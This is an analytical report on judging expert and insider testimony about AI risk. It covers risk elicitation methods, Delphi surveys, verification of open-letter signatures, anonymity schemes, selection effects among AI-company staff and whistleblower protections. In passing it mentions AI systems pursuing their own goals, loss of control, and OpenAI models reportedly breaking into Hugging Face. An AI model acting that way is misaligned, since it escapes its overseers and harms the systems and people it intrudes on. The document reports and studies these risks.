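Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 25 groups, six attempts, 12% and $2.2 million, the expected damage rises to $39.6 million. Four modest increases nearly double the total, and an official who doubts the result can see which of the four to question.

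The researchers linked each part to tests of AI ability. They would name a task from a test and ask experts to suppose it was the hardest coding task an AI model could do. The experts would then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a given type of malware. They did this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so the researchers could later use a new model's test results to look up its estimated risk. One complete risk model could take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

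*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine human experts took part for only one kind, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, language models simulated experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible values. In seven of the nine cases, the estimated damage was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without AI.

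The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the human experts' but often much lower quantities, so they predicted less total damage. They were also more confident, especially about very capable AI, where the human experts were least sure. Replacing the human panel with the simulated one would therefore have produced a lower estimate of the risk and less warning that the estimate might be wrong.

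The researchers also tested their reviewers by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities for the risk without AI, three of which had been falsified along with their explanations. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence that written reasons let a specialist catch bad figures about familiar attacks, but the test involved only one person and no forecasts about future AI.

To combine the answers, the analysts ran thousands of simulations, each using one randomly chosen expert's figures for every part of the calculation. This avoids mixing one expert's estimate of many weak attackers with another's estimate of a few strong ones, but it still gives each expert equal weight. The researchers advise against using the exact totals for decisions yet. They defend publishing them because specific figures show where experts disagree and are easier to test than a prediction that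 AI will "significantly" increase attacks. For example, if a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses barely change, its assumptions need rechecking.

### What 272 experts agreed on

The largest Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. Of its 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Only nine participants reported working for a frontier AI company.

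For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would continue as usual and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. In later rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers, other participants' anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. On the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, for example, one participant expected that by 2030 models would complete 40-to-80-hour engineering projects, while others doubted that AI could have goals of its own.

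The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% with business as usual and about 12% with precautions. Because the study counted very large financial losses as catastrophes, neither figure is a probability of extinction. The organisers also deliberately left the precautions vague, so participants did not all imagine the same ones.

Participants in the study used a five-point scale to rate who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. The organisers declared a consensus on a rating if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and enough participants had chosen the median itself. The main text defines "enough" as more than 60%, but the supplement defines it as more than 50%.

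Participants reached consensus 81% of the time when their median rating of a group's vulnerability was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". The organisers conclude that experts agree most about who is in the greatest danger. Part of the gap may come from the test for consensus. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the participants must have chosen 5, which already meets most of the second requirement. With a median of 3, participants could be split evenly among 2, 3 and 4.

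The study reports no overall consensus rate, and its organisers did not apply their consensus test to the chances of catastrophe because they thought it unsuitable for answers spread over five levels. They acknowledge that participants differed sharply over how much probability to give the worst outcomes. The 21.5% is therefore an equal-weight average of conflicting answers, and officials should read it beside the published distributions. Participants rated AI developers and governments as the most responsible for nearly every risk, but this agreement doesn't make the 21.5% more reliable, because someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could give the same rating.

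### Earthquake panels at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have dealt with similar disagreements about earthquakes. In the 1980s, two large studies produced very different estimates of seismic hazard at the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States. In one study, a single expert on ground shaking had an unusually large effect on the average. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two partners set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which reported in 1997 that many of the problems came from how the studies used their experts rather than from the science.

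The committee's procedure gives participants separate roles. Resource experts supply data, and proponents argue for a particular theory or model. Evaluators question both groups, examine all the serious alternatives, and must then represent the full range of technically defensible views, including those they do not hold. An independent peer review panel observes the whole process and can object if the evaluators ignore a credible model or fail to justify a choice. The most thorough versions involve several workshops and can take years.

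An expert can hold an opinion that isn't technically defensible. Even an eminent proponent can lose influence if their model conflicts with the earthquake record. A view that fits the evidence stays in the analysis even if only one person supports it. The evaluators set out the surviving alternatives as branches of a tree, weight each branch and calculate the hazard for every path. The regulator receives an average and the spread around it, and can trace a high or low result back to the assumptions that produced it.

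An AI panel could use the same roles. Company staff would make good resource experts on unreleased models and could argue as proponents for their own view of the danger, while people from outside the companies evaluated the arguments. Insiders would then inform the panel without also deciding how much weight their knowledge deserved. However, seismologists can estimate the frequency of large earthquakes from records of many small ones, so evaluators can reject some earthquake models on the evidence. Evaluators would have much less evidence for testing models of AI catastrophe, and the range of defensible views might stay too wide to be of much use.

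### Written assessments by international panels

The *International AI Safety Report* describes the evidence and disagreements in prose. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel that comments on the work, but the chair and the writers control the content. This lets governments point out errors without giving them a veto over unwelcome findings.

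The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement in its text instead of taking votes or pooling probabilities. On loss of control, for example, the January 2025 edition said that some experts consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be severe. An official learns more about how experts disagree from this description than from an average. But it doesn't show how many experts hold each view, and one reader may take "modest" to mean 0.1% while another takes it to mean 10%.

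The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel is meant to summarise policy-relevant evidence each year without prescribing policy. Governments therefore have more say over who sits on the panel than over who writes Bengio's report. This may make the panel's summaries more acceptable to them, but it also lets them favour candidates whose views suit them.

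Both bodies resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research for governments. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe liked the panel's practice of comparing many independently built models. They also said that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of risk, and that it has tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI companies and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to play down danger. Signed dissents, like those judges write, would help officials see whether a mildly worded finding reflects the evidence or a compromise.

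### Doubts about eliciting AI risk at all

The 22 workshop participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Many of their doubts apply as much to estimates given with reasons as to those given without. According to Jackson and colleagues, experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data. Dividing a catastrophe into many small steps may only make the answer look more precise. The steps also depend on one another. Ten parameters have 45 possible pairwise links, and most current models omit them all. Small changes in uncertain assumptions can then produce very different conclusions.

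Participants also worried about what the models leave out. A panel can examine only a few of the ways AI might cause harm, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but not that a system is safe. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other from month to month, so even a careful estimate can become outdated soon after the experts finish it.

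Even so, Jackson and colleagues call elicitation "an invaluable resource" where other data are scarce, and they suggest ways to make it less fragile. Analysts could test single steps, for instance by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the experts' predictions. They could list the assumptions behind each estimate and revise the list when a much more capable model or a new kind of attack appears. They could build several models with different assumptions. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold even though the same safeguard prevents the most damage in both. An official dividing a fixed budget among safeguards could act on that result, but one deciding whether a system is safe enough to release would still need to know how large the risk is.

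## Checking identity, employment and expertise

Officials need to know whose opinion they are getting, however they collect it. Organisers of a survey or panel choose whom to invite, but a signed statement usually starts with a web form that anyone can fill in. A reader who sees "research scientist, Google" beside a name has to trust that the person exists and agreed to sign, that they work at Google, and that they know the subject. Organisers mostly check the person's identity, consent and employment rather than their expertise.

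### What each check can establish

| Check | Does the person exist? | Do they work there? | Do they know the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link sent to any email address | Weak evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Link sent to a work address | Good evidence | Good evidence | No evidence |
| Photo of a staff badge or contract | Fair evidence | Fair evidence | A little, if it gives a job title |
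| ORCID, a researcher's identifier | Fair evidence | Weak evidence | Some evidence, if it lists publications |
| Direct contact | Good evidence | Depends on the questions | Depends on the questions |
| Manual review | Catches implausible entries | Catches implausible entries | Some evidence, if reviewers look up the person's work |

Confirming a signature by email proves only that somebody controls the mailbox. In October 2020 the journalist Nafeez Ahmed tested the Great Barrington Declaration, a petition against Covid lockdowns, by signing as a professor called "Mad Scientist" with an invented Harvard doctorate. According to the Washington Examiner, Ahmed confirmed the entry by email and was classed as a medical and public health scientist.

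A work email address is harder to fake because the employer issues it. But a contractor or recruiter may have the same kind of address as the head of research, and former employees lose theirs when they leave. The employer also runs the mail system and may be able to see the confirmation message, which is a problem for anyone who wants to sign secretly. A photo of a badge or contract avoids the mail system, but someone could edit it, and an organiser may not know what a genuine badge or contract looks like.

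Researchers can also use ORCID, a free service that gives each of them a permanent number and a public profile. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page lets people sign with ORCID or email. Those who use ORCID get a badge linked to their profile, which may list their papers. Signing from a university address gives a badge naming the university's domain. This is better evidence of where someone works, since people can enter their own affiliations on ORCID, but it doesn't show what they study. ORCID is less useful for checking company staff, many of whom publish little.

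### False names

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Sam Altman and Bill Gates briefly appeared at the top of the list of signatories. By signing, Altman would have been asking his own company, OpenAI, to pause its work. The institute confirmed to Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake (*Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*). The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* adds that the roughly 1,800 signatures included those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly disagreed with the letter.

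The Future of Life Institute used to add names first and remove false ones when somebody noticed. After false names appeared, it held new ones back until staff could vet them. It now has two tiers. Every published signature must pass email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. The institute calls a signature "verified" only if it has also contacted the person directly or can link to a public declaration that they signed. The higher tier protects well against someone impersonating a celebrity, but a little-known engineer may stay in the lower tier despite being genuine.

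The Center for AI Safety, or CAIS, took more care with its extinction statement two months later. Signatories had to confirm a work email address, and CAIS told them it might also contact them to check their identity. Some real people missed the confirmation email, and some confirmed entries still looked suspicious and needed further checks. CAIS published only the names of signatories above a certain level of standing, because it thought this would give the statement more authority. Inclusion on the list is therefore some evidence of expertise, but it depends on the organisers' opinion of who matters. The length of the published list also doesn't show how many people signed.

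False names are an old problem. In 1998 the Oregon petition, which disputed the dangers of global warming, collected 15,000 signatures, and its supporters cited it in congressional hearings and on the Senate floor. The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998) reported that the list included John Grisham, Perry Mason and a member of the Spice Girls. The organisers deleted the Spice Girl, Geri Halliwell, but insisted that their Perry Mason was a real chemist with a doctorate, according to a reply reposted by the blogger mcryanmac in *Explanation* (2007). A reviewer who deletes every name that looks like a joke may remove real people.

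Joke names get far more attention than their number deserves. In 2019, 11,258 people signed a statement by scientists declaring a climate emergency, and The Washington Times (2019) led its report with "Micky Mouse" and the headmaster of Hogwarts. A few days later, an editorial in the same paper put the number of bogus signatures at 34, or 0.3% of the total. Opponents may have added some of them to discredit the list.

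The Oregon petition's lack of climate specialists was a much bigger problem than its joke names. By 2009 it had about 30,000 signatures. DeSmog's *The 30,000 Global Warming Petition is Easily-Debunked Propaganda* (2009) pointed out that the petition's own website listed 39 of the signatories under climatology and 113 under atmospheric science, together 0.5% of the list. Adding the 341 meteorologists raises the share to only 1.6%.

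Even those who claimed the right qualifications were doubtful support. Snopes describes a check from 2001, in which Scientific American took a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in climate science. The magazine could identify 26 of them:

- Eleven still agreed with the petition, but only three of these had relevant expertise.
- Six would no longer sign it.
- Three did not remember it.
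- One had died.
- Five did not answer repeated messages.

The magazine could therefore confirm continuing support from 11 of the 30, or 37%. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about a fifth to just over half, but even the upper figure would embarrass the organisers. An email link would not have revealed this.

An official could order a similar audit of a letter about AI at little cost. If 5% of the names on a long list were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. So if all 60 names proved genuine, that would be good evidence that fewer than 5% of the names on the list are false, whether it has a thousand names or thirty thousand. But the auditor has to find the people in the sample, which is difficult when they signed anonymously.

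### We Will Not Be Divided

Employees of Google and OpenAI faced this difficulty in February 2026, when they signed the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. The Pentagon wanted both companies to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. The employees urged their leaders to refuse them too, especially domestic mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. They accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

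The letter could defeat that strategy only if readers believed that its signatories, including the anonymous ones, really worked at Google or OpenAI. The organisers said they were independent of any AI company or political group and promised to verify every signature, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). When Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared, the letter had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half of the signatories had given their names. By 10 March the total was nearly 900, Fortune (2026) reported.

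Anonymous signatories also had to prove their employment to the organisers, who kept their names off the public list and deleted their data after the check. The organisers disclosed that they had admitted one impostor and that two people had signed twice. Three errors among nearly 900 signatures is again about 0.3%. Publishing this low rate gave readers something to judge the procedure by, but the rate covers only the errors the organisers noticed.

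Deleting the data protects people if a hacker or a court later obtains the organisers' files, but it also makes an audit impossible and duplicates harder to catch. The organisers could still catch duplicates by replacing each email address with a code, using a formula that always turns the same address into the same code. If the formula is simple, an employer that obtained the codes could run its staff directory through it and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this as long as the key stays secret, and the organisers can destroy the key when the list closes.

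Less is public about the checks behind *Pacing the Frontier*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the 1,273 people who had signed by then as verified but did not explain how. The organisers knew more than they published in at least one case. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" signed with a real name, and the organisers chose to display the pseudonym.

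### The jobs behind the signatures

The first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list gives job titles for some of the 867 named signatories. They range widely:

| Kind of work | Examples of titles | What the person has probably seen |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Chief executive, chief scientist, head of safety | Plans and results from many teams |
| Building models | Researcher or engineer in pretraining or reinforcement learning | How fast new models improve |
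| Safety and evaluation | Alignment researcher, evaluation scientist | Failed tests and weak safeguards |
| Security | Security engineer, deputy chief information security officer | Attacks and attempted break-ins |
| Products and other engineering | Product manager, data engineer, mobile developer | How people use released models |
| Sales, recruiting and support | Account executive, recruiter, user operations manager | Little about risk beyond what colleagues tell them |

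Few of the signatories who give a job title work in sales or recruiting. Three have recruiting titles, and eight are account executives or work in "GTM" ("go-to-market"), which means sales and related work. But about half of the named signatories and all 267 anonymous ones give an employer and no title, so the list gives titles for well under half of its 1,134 signatories.

The titles can also be misleading. The most common is "Member of Technical Staff", which Anthropic and OpenAI use for people at very different levels. Nicholas Joseph, who runs the training of Anthropic's base models, has that title. Jan Leike of Anthropic and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI have no title on the list, although thezvi includes both among its key figures. Not everyone on the list is strictly an employee of a frontier company, since it includes a consultant and a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit.

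Organisers could fix much of this by asking a few more questions. If a list gave each person's field, years of experience and access to unreleased models, an official could count the safety researchers separately.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

An official who knows exactly who signed still has to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), and described five kinds of evidence:

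- The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'. A layperson may be unable to follow the technical details but can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other keeps avoiding them.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including the universities and employers that award degrees and posts.
- The experts' interests and biases.
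- The experts' track records.

Goldman warns against counting supporters without asking how they reached their opinion. If a follower always repeats what a leader believes, the follower is as likely to agree when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right, so the agreement should not change a listener's confidence. A supporter adds evidence only if they would have been more likely to disagree had the leader been wrong.

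Goldman points out that laypeople can often check a prediction they could not have made, so an expert's track record can be useful even to someone who doesn't understand the subject. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day, though few people could have calculated the date. Likewise, an official can check whether an AI model passed a test by the date an engineer predicted without knowing how the engineer made the prediction.

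A list of signatures mainly shows that the signatories agree. Their job titles are partial evidence that others have judged them competent, and their employers' names hint at their interests. But a signature alone includes no argument or track record, the two kinds of evidence that depend least on anyone's reputation.

### Whether status predicts accuracy

Research on other professions suggests that a job title is a poor substitute for a missing track record, because senior or famous people are not reliably more accurate. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A doctorate or long experience made little difference to accuracy, and the experts the media consulted most did worse than their less famous colleagues.

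Experience also adds little to accuracy in psychology. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who made judgments such as diagnoses and forecasts of how patients would fare. More experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time. Ratings by colleagues were no better a guide to accuracy in the panels that Colson and Cooke describe.

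All these comparisons are between people who already have some expertise, so they don't imply that an AI engineer knows no more about AI than a member of the public. A doctorate may help policymakers decide whom to invite to a panel without helping them rank the people who come.

Feedback probably matters as well. Clinicians often don't learn what happened to a patient, whereas an engineer who predicts that a change will improve a model may find out within days. Senior AI staff may therefore deserve some of their reputation for judging what models will soon be able to do. Nobody has had that kind of practice predicting catastrophes, so officials should give a chief scientist's title much less weight on that subject.

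### Anonymity against checkability

People can speak more freely if their employer can't identify them, and they use anonymity most when they have most to fear. Under a quarter of the first-day signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, which senior executives also signed, were anonymous, compared with about half for *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked companies to defy the Pentagon. In late 2025, over 1,000 Amazon employees sent their chief executive a letter warning that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage", and published it without any of their names (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*).

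An outsider can't look up an unnamed signatory's work or ask what they have seen. Publishing their job title would help, but it might identify them. One anonymous signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* works at Mistral and another at Imbue. Both companies are much smaller than Google, so a manager there might be able to guess who the signatory is from the title alone.

Anonymity is a small problem when an insider reports a fact that a regulator can check against company documents, but a much bigger one when the insider offers only an opinion. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written by insiders in 2024, asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Such a channel would suit factual reports.

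Cryptographers have a method that could make such a process work without anyone having to trust a promise to delete data. In the 1980s David Chaum invented the blind signature, a digital stamp that someone can put on a number without seeing it. An independent body could use it as follows:

1. An employee picks a long random number and disguises it with a second secret number.
2. The body checks the employee's identity and job, then stamps the disguised number.
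3. The employee removes the disguise, which leaves a valid stamp on the original number.
4. The employee later submits that number and its stamp with an anonymous statement.

Anyone can confirm that the stamp is genuine, but even the body that issued it can't tell which employee the number belongs to. Because each number works only once, nobody can sign twice unless the body stamps two numbers for them. The body could also use a different stamp for safety researchers, if there are enough of them to keep each one anonymous. Readers would still have to trust the body not to stamp numbers for people who don't exist.

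These checks don't show whether an anonymous expert has good judgment, but a forecasting record could. If an insider made forecasts under the same pseudonym for several years, anyone could score the forecasts, and officials could learn how accurate the person is without learning who they are. The insider would have to avoid questions that only a few colleagues could answer well, because a run of accurate forecasts about one company's unreleased models would soon reveal their identity.

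## Who joins, stays and speaks

A checked job title shows where a signatory works, but not how typical that person is of everyone qualified to judge AI risk. Officials hear from insiders only after those people have chosen to work at an AI company, got through its hiring process, stayed or left, and decided to speak. Each of these four gates can produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people heard differ systematically from those not heard. People dispute the direction of the distortion because there are plausible reasons on both sides:

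| Gate | Why officials might hear too little worry | Why they might hear too much |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | People who think the work too dangerous stay away | People who expect little from AI also stay away |
| Hiring | Companies may avoid applicants who seem likely to object | Companies recruit safety specialists |
| Leaving | The most worried resign, so the remaining staff are calmer | Resignations in protest get more attention than quiet careers |
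| Speaking | Staff fear dismissal or have promised confidentiality | Contented staff have little reason to speak |

### Joining and hiring

Some people join AI companies because they are worried about AI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe how they came to OpenAI. Korbak wrote a doctorate on making language models behave as people intend, Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied AI misalignment. One participant in a 2026 summit on existential risk thought most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". Nobody keeps a similar record of researchers who turned down such jobs on principle, so the evidence mostly covers people who joined.

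Suppose 1,000 qualified researchers fall into three groups. The two right-hand columns show how many join an AI company if the most worried mostly refuse, and how many join if somewhat more of them accept.

| Researchers' view of AI | Number | Their estimate of catastrophe | Join, if the worried mostly refuse | Join, if more of the worried accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will remain an ordinary tool | 600 | 1% | 30 | 30 |
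| It will transform society, manageably | 300 | 5% | 60 | 60 |
| It will transform society and probably escape control | 100 | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| **Mean estimate** | | **7.1%** | **4.7%** | **8.3%** |
| **Median estimate** | | **1%** | **5%** | **5%** |

Eight people's decisions determine whether employees' mean estimate is lower or higher than the mean for all 1,000 researchers. The median rises from 1% to 5% in both cases, because most people who expect little from AI have jobs elsewhere. So if a survey found that company staff typically gave higher estimates than academics, an official couldn't conclude that unreleased models had alarmed the staff, who might have held the same views before they applied.

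Companies then choose among the applicants, and the mix of jobs they fill affects the average opinion of their staff. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry engineers and researchers 3.57. If a company employed only these two groups, with the same average scores, safety researchers would have to make up more than 28% of its staff to bring the overall average below the neutral 3.

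That figure is only an illustration. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven researchers answered, and most of those in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the study. Still, a company could change its staff's average estimate by expanding its sales department, without any new evidence about AI.

### Leaving

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Two current employees publicly agreed with him. Earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that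 AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that public support from key staff who were staying was new.

Coxon had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, along with 1,133 others. His resignation in September drew far more public attention than his signature, but both reflect the view of one person. The resignation does show how strongly he held that view, since he gave up a job over it.

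Resignations can also make the remaining staff look less worried. If 20 of 100 employees put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80 put it at 3%, the mean is 8.4%. If ten of the more worried employees then leave, the mean among those who stay falls to 6%, although nobody has changed their mind. An official would get an estimate of 6% from polling only current staff and 30% from reading only resignation letters.

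Officials seldom know why people leave AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, suspected that safety researchers who left in 2024 shared his belief that the company was fairly close to artificial general intelligence and not ready to handle it, but he could not speak to the reasoning behind every resignation (Fortune, 2024). People also leave for better pay or because they lost an unrelated internal argument, and a former employee who is alarmed may assume that the others who left are too.

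Many who leave one AI company join another. VentureBeat named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led an OpenAI safety team, among the prominent departures of 2024. Both signed the July 2026 statement, Leike as an Anthropic employee and Sutskever, as Willison noted, from Safe Superintelligence. Moves like Leike's shift worried people from OpenAI to Anthropic, which may help explain why Anthropic supplied so many of the signatures. They change how the companies compare, but not what insiders as a whole believe.

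### How many employees signed

Dividing signatures by headcount gives a rough participation rate for each company. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, publish their headcounts, and the table uses those from the end of 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown too fast for an old figure to be useful, so the table uses an assumed range of 3,000 to 8,000 employees at each in July 2026.

| Company | First-day signatures | Employees | Participation |
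|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 3,000 to 8,000 (assumed) | 7% to 18% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3,000 to 8,000 (assumed) | 4% to 11% |
| Google | 191 | about 183,000 | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | about 74,000 | 0.08% |

The rates for Google and Meta are almost meaningless, because most of their employees work on advertising, phones, social networks and other products. If Google's AI division had 6,000 people and all 191 signatories worked there, the division's rate would be about 3%. Andrew Trask estimated that 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed. That implies a total of about 26,000 staff, far fewer than Google alone employs, so Trask presumably left out most of Google. Korbak and colleagues later put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, a fifth more than on the first day.

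Even the highest of these rates is too low to show that most of a company's staff publicly backed the statement. How much an official can infer about the views of those who didn't sign depends on how readily supporters signed. Suppose that half of Anthropic's staff agreed with the statement, a fifth of those who agreed signed it, and nobody else did. Participation would be 10%, which is within the range in the table. Of every 100 employees, 90 would not have signed, and 40 of those 90, or 44%, would agree with the statement. An official who initially thought an employee was 50% likely to agree should therefore lower that estimate only to 44% on learning that the employee hadn't signed.

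Silence would be stronger evidence of disagreement if signing were easier or more expected. If four-fifths of supporters had signed, only 17% of the people who didn't sign would agree with the statement. Silence is therefore better evidence of disagreement from a safety researcher who certainly saw the text, and whose managers had signed it, than from an engineer in a distant office. To take account of this difference, officials would need to know who was invited to sign. They could also ask each company how many people it employed in each department on 28 July, to replace the assumed headcounts with real ones.

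### What employees can safely say

In 2024 some AI employees had a strong reason to keep quiet even after leaving. Departing OpenAI staff had faced non-disparagement agreements and could lose their shares in the company for criticising it. Outrage on social media led OpenAI to release all its former employees from those agreements, according to Newsday. In June 2024 *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to stop using such terms. Four of its signatories signed anonymously as current OpenAI employees.

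OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)). A hotline lets employees report a problem to the company, but it doesn't inform the government. It also would not remove the "chilling effect" that Kokotajlo described on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote to Sam Altman to ask about OpenAI's whistleblower protections so they could judge whether federal intervention might be necessary.

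The limits on speech became a public dispute again in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed dismissing Korbak, Wang and Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The researchers said OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

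Each of the three gave a different account of the reason for their dismissal:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that was helping to investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sending them.
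- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, accidentally opened a sensitive message, and reported this to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said all three had broken its policies more than once, and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' safety recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors inside OpenAI (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

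The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI did not say publicly which information each person had allegedly mishandled, and the researchers had an obvious interest in defending their own conduct. METR, which might have known more about Korbak's case, declined to comment to NPR.

The dismissals could discourage others from speaking even if OpenAI's account is correct. Korbak and colleagues warned that employees no longer knew which contacts with outsiders the company allowed, and a cautious employee may avoid all of them. Fear of dismissal had not stopped hundreds of OpenAI employees from signing the July statement, but the company endorsed that statement, and it contained general opinions and no confidential details. Korbak and Balesni's dispute with OpenAI was about exchanges with outsiders on particular investigations and plans. If employees conclude that only general opinions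 are safe to share, officials will hear plenty of those but few of the facts that only insiders can supply.

The law protects some disclosures of those facts. The *Right to Warn* signatories objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

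SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow, though. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most of the people who signed the July statement. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to address the problem, but not disclosures to journalists, on social media or to independent evaluators such as METR. An evaluation researcher who tells the attorney general about a concealed test failure therefore has much better protection under this law than a product engineer who posts that AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster.

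Securities law can also keep employees quiet. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, registers shares for sale to the public. Companies preparing such a sale usually restrict what staff say in public, because the law limits how they may promote the shares. If Anthropic employees post fewer warnings in the following months, that will be poor evidence that they are less worried.

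### How worry differs between groups

Selection can produce large differences even when everyone speaks freely. In February 2026, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, compared with 5% among the AI authors surveyed in 2023. The lowest of the 59 answers was also 5%.

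Some of the gap comes from differences between the questions. The summit's question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, and one participant said most of their estimate for full extinction came from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. AI had also progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys.

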